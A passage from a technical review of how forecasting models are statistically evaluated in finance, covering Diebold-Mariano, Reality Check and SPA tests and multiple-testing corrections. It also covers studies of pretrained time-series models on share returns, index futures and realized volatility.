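| Canadian dollar | 0.841 / 1.000 | 0.723 / 0.987 | 0.509 / 0.881 | 0.486 / 0.848 |
| German mark | 0.827 / 0.840 | 0.687 / 0.839 | 0.527 / 0.363 | 0.449 / 0.245 |
| British pound | 0.951 / 0.899 | 0.851 / 0.812 | 0.472 / 0.278 | 0.015 / 0.008 |
| Japanese yen | 0.876 / 0.746 | 0.706 / 0.595 | 0.389 / 0.347 | 0.104 / 0.025 |
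| French franc | 0.597 / 0.300 | 0.586 / 0.487 | 0.168 / 0.028 | 0.093 / 0.107 |

Four of the 40 p-values are below 0.05: the pound's direction in both periods, the yen's direction in the shorter period and the franc's trading return in the shorter period. Neither the network nor the combination had the best score in any of these cases. The varying-coefficient model was best for the yen, with 57.4% of directions correct compared with 46.8% for the benchmark. The polynomial model was best for the franc. None of the four p-values meets the 0.00125 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests.

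The best forecaster of the pound's direction was the rule that always predicts a rise, which was right in 54.4% of the 612 weeks. The benchmark predicted the direction of the average change over the previous 613 weeks. That was a poor guide to the following weeks, and the benchmark was right in only 46.6% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. The Reality Check correctly detected that at least one forecaster beat the benchmark, but the success of a rule that ignores past exchange rates is not evidence that they help with forecasting.

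Tested on its own, the neural network was significantly better than the benchmark in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Its squared error was lower than the benchmark's in only one of ten cases. The network had 22 weights besides the constant. By the rule for linear regression, a model with that many weights, trained on 613 weeks of data, would have a squared error about 3.6% above the benchmark's on an unpredictable series. The network's actual squared error was higher than the benchmark's by an average of 3.3% across the five currencies.

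The combination did better. Its squared error was lower than the benchmark's in nine of ten cases, though never by more than 0.6%. It was individually significant in 10 of the 40 comparisons. For the franc over 612 weeks, its p-value on squared error was 0.008. Multiplying that by five, the number of models, gives 0.04, yet the Reality Check's p-value was 0.597. The Reality Check compares raw averages, so its statistic came from the polynomial model, which had a larger but much noisier advantage. A studentised test such as Hansen's might have rejected the null hypothesis here. Hong and Lee also suggested that low power might explain their insignificant results.

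Their justification for not re-estimating the models in each resample is also flawed. It relies on White's condition that $(n/R)\log\log R$ approaches zero, and they reported values of 0.444 and 0.232 for this expression. They used base-10 logarithms, whereas natural logarithms, the usual choice in this theory, give 1.86 and 0.95. The condition concerns a limit, so no single value can satisfy or violate it, but these are not obviously small. The rolling windows are a better justification, because Giacomini and White's theory for windows of limited length does not need the condition.

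### From US shares to pretrained models

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared machine-learning forecasts of US share returns using a Diebold-Mariano test adapted to thousands of shares at once, with a Bonferroni adjustment for the number of models. Because shares move together, a million forecasts made on the same few hundred dates provide far fewer than a million independent observations. Gu, Kelly and Xiu therefore averaged the loss differential across shares on each date and tested whether the mean of the resulting series differed from zero.

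Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, adopted this approach for pretrained models. They forecast each US share's return above the interest rate, one day ahead, from 2001 to 2023, making 18 million forecasts on about 5,800 trading days. They tested two families of pretrained models, Chronos from Amazon and TimesFM from Google. They used the released versions unchanged, adjusted the released weights to returns data (fine-tuning), and trained smaller versions from scratch on returns alone. They repeated the fine-tuning and the training from scratch every year, using only earlier data. They compared these models mainly with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method.

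The table uses figures from the November 2026 revision. The $R^2$ here is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of a forecast of zero, so it is negative when the model did worse than forecasting zero. The Sharpe ratios are before trading costs, for a portfolio that each day buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest.

| Model | $R^2$, 5 days of history | $R^2$, 512 days | Sharpe ratio, equal weights, 512 days | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size, 512 days |
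|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, as released | −46.86% | −1.37% | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −17.02% | −1.89% | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, trained on returns only | −3.18% | −0.59% | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | −27.96% | −2.80% | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| TimesFM 2, fine-tuned | −529.52% | −146.79% | −0.73 | −0.07 |

Every $R^2$ in the table is negative, so a one-sided test on squared error could not reject the zero forecast in favor of any of these models. The released models' original training data may overlap with the evaluation period, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Fine-tuning made TimesFM 2 far worse.

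The Sharpe ratios are better because the portfolio depends only on how the model ranks shares, and a model can rank them usefully even when its forecasts are the wrong size. The most extreme case was Toto, another pretrained model, which had an $R^2$ of −111% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 without training on returns. Its forecasts varied about as much as the returns, which greatly increases the squared error but does not spoil the ranking.

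Ranking skill is evidence against the hypothesis that returns are unpredictable, but most of these profits would be hard to earn. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.39 to 0.32 when larger companies got more weight, so the gains came mainly from small companies. Its $R^2$ was about 0.57% for small companies and negative for large ones. Trading the whole portfolio daily is also expensive, and at a cost of 0.4%, every specification in the study's cost tables lost money.

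Rahimikia and colleagues used the modified Diebold-Mariano test to compare ten conventional models, each with four lengths of history, which makes 780 pairs. They did not correct for the number of pairs, but warned readers about it. A two-sided Bonferroni correction would require a statistic of about 4.0 instead of 1.96. CatBoost's advantage over two small neural networks trained from scratch remains significant with the correction, with statistics of 8.9 or more. Some weaker findings do not. For example, XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, did better with 21 days of history than with 252, but the statistic of 3.64 is significant only without the correction.

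### Ten tests on five shares

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, compared six pretrained models, used without adjustment, with five neural networks on the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. They trained the five networks separately on each share's history up to August 2024. In each of ten windows between August 2024 and February 2026, every model received the last 512 returns and forecast the next 20 business days. The authors scored the forecasts by absolute error and by "skill", the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a forecast of zero.

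Pretrained models had the lowest error in eight of ten tasks (five shares, with returns measured in two ways). But in six of the ten tasks, even the best model had negative skill, meaning that it did worse than a forecast of zero.

The paper reports ten one-sided Diebold-Mariano tests against the zero forecast, two for each share:

| Share | Model | Skill | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | TimesFM-2.5 | −3.2% | 0.9999 |
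| Apple | iTransformer | −2.5% | 0.8458 |
| Amazon | Chronos | 8.6% | 0.0421 |
| Amazon | iTransformer | −2.8% | 0.9126 |
| Google | Moirai-2.0 | 22.9% | 0.0421 |
| Google | iTransformer | −0.6% | 0.5950 |
| JPMorgan | TimesFM-2.5 | −4.7% | 0.9999 |
| JPMorgan | iTransformer | −0.6% | 0.6091 |
| Meta | iTransformer | −5.2% | 0.9838 |
| Meta | KAN | −5.5% | 0.9784 |

The smallest p-value is 0.0421, above the $0.05/10 = 0.005$ that Holm's procedure requires, so the procedure rejects nothing. The adjusted p-value for both Amazon and Google is 0.42. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also rejects nothing, because the second smallest p-value would have to be 0.01 or less.

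The true family of tests is larger than ten. The study scored 11 models on five shares and two kinds of return, 110 combinations in all, and for four of the five shares the table tests the pretrained model with the lowest error on the evaluation data. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin say that readers should treat the two significant results as exploratory, and that a correction would not change their main conclusion that reliable improvements on the zero forecast are rare.

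The two significant results also look doubtful for reasons that a multiple-testing correction does not address. If errors are roughly normal, cutting absolute error by 22.9% means predicting about 41% of the variance of Google's daily returns. The paper notes that out-of-sample studies of share returns typically find less than 1%.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. A model's error and skill determine the error of the zero forecast, which should be the same for every model tested on the same share and days. For Amazon, this error is 0.0141 when calculated from Chronos's results and 0.0156 from iTransformer's. Chronos also had a skill of 8.6% on Amazon's ordinary returns but only 0.07% on its log returns, although daily ordinary and log returns are nearly equal. The most likely explanation is that the study scored some models on different days from others.

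### Index futures and a p-value of exactly 1

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, fixed the analysis plan before scoring the forecasts. The study covers futures on the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 share indices, with forecasts 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Five pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) received the last 400 observations in one of four forms:

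- prices
- returns
- returns divided by a running estimate of volatility
- returns measured on a "volume clock", which starts a new observation each time a fixed number of contracts has traded

Upadhyay tested 160 combinations, or "cells", of five models, four forms of input, four horizons and two markets. The benchmark was a forecast of no change, and the loss was absolute error. A cell counted as a success only if its error was at least 0.5% below the benchmark's and a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by resampling whole days, showed an improvement.

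The main evaluation data ran from January 2025 to May 2026 for the Nasdaq futures and to April 2026 for the S&P futures. None of the 160 cells beat the benchmark. The best cell's error was 0.7% higher than that of the "no change" forecast, and every cell's 95% interval contained only values worse than the benchmark. Upadhyay then scored 120 cells, without the volume clock, on 39 days in September and October 2026, after every model had been released. None of these beat the benchmark either.

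The SPA test covered 60 of the 80 cells in each market. It left out the cells that used prices as input, because it was meant to test whether a different input would let the models beat the benchmark. In both markets the test statistic was exactly 0 and the p-value was 1.000.

All 60 cells lost to the benchmark, so the SPA statistic is zero by definition and the p-value is 1. Both would be the same whether the models lost by 0.7% or by a factor of 100. The intervals for the individual cells are much more informative because they show how much each model lost by.

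The models lost mainly because their forecasts were too large. Upadhyay gave the models real one-minute price moves with randomly assigned signs. The forecasts were 0.92 to 1.14 times as large as on the real data, so the models forecast moves of about the same size even when direction was unpredictable. On earlier development data, Upadhyay also multiplied each set of return-based forecasts by the factor that worked best in hindsight. The best error ratios, relative to a "no change" forecast, were then between 0.9965 and 1.002, and none reached the required 0.995. Shrinking the forecasts removed most of the excess error but left almost no information about direction.

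Errors were largest with the volume clock, up to 139 times the benchmark's. The volume clock required some models to forecast more than a thousand steps ahead, far beyond what their designers intended, so this result is weak evidence about volume clocks in general.

Upadhyay also tested a daily signal from Kronos, a model pretrained on financial price records. On the main Nasdaq data, the rank correlation between its forecasts and the next day's returns was 0.116, with a p-value of 0.015. But the plan also required trading on the signal to beat trading in random directions, and it did not. Trading on the signal earned \$4,682, compared with \$13,587 from always holding the index. In the later Nasdaq data, the correlation was −0.008. In the later S&P data, it was 0.228, with a p-value of 0.004, and the signal also met the trading condition.

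The S&P result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for Upadhyay's five daily tests, with a p-value of 0.02. Upadhyay does not claim it as a discovery, because the plan had named the main Nasdaq data as the deciding test and the S&P as a secondary market. The very different results for two closely related indices over nearly the same months also suggest luck, though new data could settle the question.

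The study's plan was less secure than a publicly registered one. Upadhyay recorded a digital fingerprint of each version on a local computer but did not keep the earlier versions. Before the plan was final, the data-preparation software had also printed the average and standard deviation of returns for the evaluation periods.

### What the futures study could have detected

To find out how large an effect had to be for the study to detect it, Upadhyay planted artificial signals in the data. The artificial series kept the size of every real one-minute move but replaced the signs. Each move repeated the direction of the previous one with probability $0.5 + \delta$. With $\delta = 0$ the direction is unpredictable, and with $\delta = 0.3$ it repeats 80% of the time. Each experiment used 2,000 forecasts, and Upadhyay ran 11 versions of each.

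A forecaster "detected" the signal if it had a lower absolute error than "no change", a significantly lower squared error and a significantly positive rank correlation with the outcomes. The table gives the number of detections in 11 runs. The oracle forecaster knows the planted rule. Ridge regression is a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Upadhyay fitted it to series with the same kind of signal.

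| Market and horizon | Chance that a move repeats the last direction | Oracle | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The signal weakens with the horizon. If the last move was up, the expected direction $k$ minutes later is $(2\delta)^k$, on a scale where 1 means certainly up and −1 certainly down. With $\delta = 0.3$ and moves of equal size, the expected total over 5 minutes is

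$$0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots + 0.6^5 = 1.38$$

times the size of a one-minute move, and over 30 minutes it is only 1.50. The variance of the total grows from 13.1 to 112.5 over the same range. The predictable share of the variance is therefore about $1.38^2/13.1 = 15\%$ at 5 minutes and $1.50^2/112.5 = 2\%$ at 30 minutes. These shares imply that the oracle's absolute error should be about 0.92 and 0.99 times the benchmark's. Upadhyay reports 0.914 to 0.927 and 0.988 to 0.990.

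By the same calculation, the predictable share at 5 minutes is about 0.9% when directions repeat 60% of the time and about 0.2% when they repeat 55%. With 2,000 forecasts, a perfect forecaster would have a significantly lower squared error about 69% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. In the experiment, the oracle rarely detected signals with $\delta$ below 0.1, so failing to detect one that weak is not informative.

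The evaluation on real data was larger, with about 4,000 Nasdaq forecasts at the 30-minute horizon (333 days with 12 each). By the earlier power formula, a single forecaster that captured all the predictable variation would have an 80% chance of a significant result if that variation were about 0.6% of the total variance. Correcting for the search over cells would raise the 0.6% threshold. A real but smaller pattern could easily go undetected.

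The pretrained models' detection counts are low partly because the definition of detection is strict. At 5 minutes with the strongest signal, the five models' absolute errors were mostly 0.95 to 0.98 times the benchmark's, and their rank correlations were about two-thirds of the oracle's. They recovered part of the pattern but often failed the squared-error requirement. At 30 minutes, Chronos-2 and TiRex did 7% to 12% worse than "no change", although the oracle could still use the signal.

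The pretrained models' failure on real returns is weak evidence that returns are unpredictable, because two of these models also failed at 30 minutes on data with a strong pattern. The ridge regression had the advantage of training on series with the planted signal, but a user who wants to find out whether a series is predictable can also fit a simple model to it.

Upadhyay also estimated the profit from trading in the direction of each forecast. The upper end of the 95% interval was higher than the trading cost in 60% of the Nasdaq cells and 29% of the S&P cells, so the data do not rule out a profitable edge in those cells. The lower end was above zero in only 7 of 160 cells, about as many as chance would produce.

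### A rank correlation that is positive on a random walk

The same futures forecasts looked good on another measure, the rank correlation between each day's forecasts and their outcomes, averaged over days. A version of Kronos scored 0.188 at 30 minutes, which would be impressive for returns. But its absolute error was 72% higher than that of a "no change" forecast, and when Upadhyay computed the rank correlation over all days together, it was −0.032.

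A rule with no skill scored even higher, with 0.348 at 30 minutes and 0.604 at 120 minutes. It forecasts that the price will return to its average of the last 400 minutes. Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.857 with the rule's.

The measure is biased because it compares each forecast with the day's average forecast, which depends on later prices. Suppose the price follows a random walk, and a forecaster makes two forecasts in a day, each equal to minus the current price. If the price rises by $e_2$ after the first forecast, the second forecast is $e_2$ lower, so the first is above the day's average. If the price falls, the first is below the average. Either way, the first forecast appears to predict the direction of the price move, although the forecaster had no information about it.

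The two forecasts differ from their average by $e_2/2$ and $-e_2/2$, and the outcomes are $e_2$ and the next change $e_3$. The covariance within the day is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{e_2}{2}\,e_2 - \frac{e_2}{2}\,e_3\right),$$

which has an expected value of $\sigma^2/4$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each change. With $n$ forecasts a day, each for the next change, Upadhyay proves that the expected covariance is $\sigma^2(n-1)/(2n)$. This approaches half the variance of a change as $n$ grows. The bias is a relative of one that statisticians have known since the 1950s, which distorts autocorrelations in short samples. Rules that expect a trend to continue have the opposite bias. One such rule scored −0.119 on the real Nasdaq data at 30 minutes and −0.133 in a simulated random walk.

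To find the right reference value, Upadhyay flipped the signs of the one-minute returns at random and scored the return-to-average rule on 200 such series.

| Horizon | Simulated random walk | Real returns with random signs | Real returns | Share of random-sign series scoring at least as high as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.09 |
| 120 minutes | 0.515 | 0.577 | 0.604 | 0.06 |

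The rule scores about 95% as high on data with no predictable direction, and the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Computing the rank correlation across many assets at the same moment avoids this bias, because the average then includes no later prices.

### Volatility, where the benchmark is hard to beat

Turbulent days cluster, so a constant forecast would be a poor benchmark for volatility. Researchers instead test whether a network beats simple models that already account for the clustering. The standard benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), a linear regression that forecasts volatility from its average over the last day, the last week and the last month. Log-HAR does the same with the logarithm of volatility.

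*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The models forecast realized volatility, the sum of squared five-minute returns within each day, at horizons of one, five and 22 trading days. The pretrained models had no training on these series.

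The main loss function was QLIKE. If $v$ is the realized variance and $h$ the forecast, a common form of it is

$$\frac{v}{h} - \ln\frac{v}{h} - 1.$$

The QLIKE loss is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.31 for a forecast of half the true variance, and 0.19 for a forecast of double the true variance, so it penalizes forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. Several pretrained models beat Log-HAR on squared error but not on QLIKE, because they tended to forecast lower variances.

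Six of the nine pretrained models did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest, with under a million weights, had a lower average loss at all three horizons. One day ahead, its loss was 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's, while the worst pretrained model's loss was 53.5% higher. Brini concludes that which pretrained model is chosen matters more than whether the model is pretrained or econometric.

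Tiny Time Mixers was the best of nine models on the evaluation data, so a test of its small lead must correct for comparing that many models. Brini used the model confidence set, which contained Tiny Time Mixers for every asset. For most assets it also contained Log-HAR, a regression, and several other models, so the data do not show that the network is better than the regression. When Brini adjusted the average level of every model's forecasts, the lead of Tiny Time Mixers disappeared at the one-day and five-day horizons. For an investor who adjusts holdings to keep volatility constant, the lead was worth a few hundredths of a percent a year before trading costs.

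The average of the Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR forecasts worked as well as the best single model and was in the model confidence set for 98% to 100% of the assets. The two models make different errors, so a network can be useful alongside a simple model even if it is no better.

Earlier work on other kinds of machine learning gave mixed results. Brini reports that Christensen and colleagues (2023) found these methods beat the HAR family, especially at longer horizons, while Branco and colleagues (2024) found simple linear models hard to beat after correcting for multiple tests.

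Upadhyay also tested volatility forecasts, and one pretrained model, Moirai 2.0, passed a test that the study had fixed in advance. On the main evaluation data, its five-minute forecasts had a QLIKE loss 2.9% lower than HAR's for the Nasdaq futures (p = 0.00012) and 1.9% lower for the S&P futures (p = 0.015).

Moirai's input, however, was returns divided by a running estimate of volatility, a weighted average of past squared returns that gives the most weight to recent ones. Used alone as a forecast, this average had a loss 4.5% lower than HAR's on the Nasdaq futures and 3.2% lower on the S&P futures. Moirai's loss was higher than the average's by 1.6% on the Nasdaq and 1.4% on the S&P, and both differences were significant. The rejection was valid against HAR, but the pretrained network did not improve on the simple average in its input. In the 39 later days, no pretrained model beat HAR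 at any horizon.
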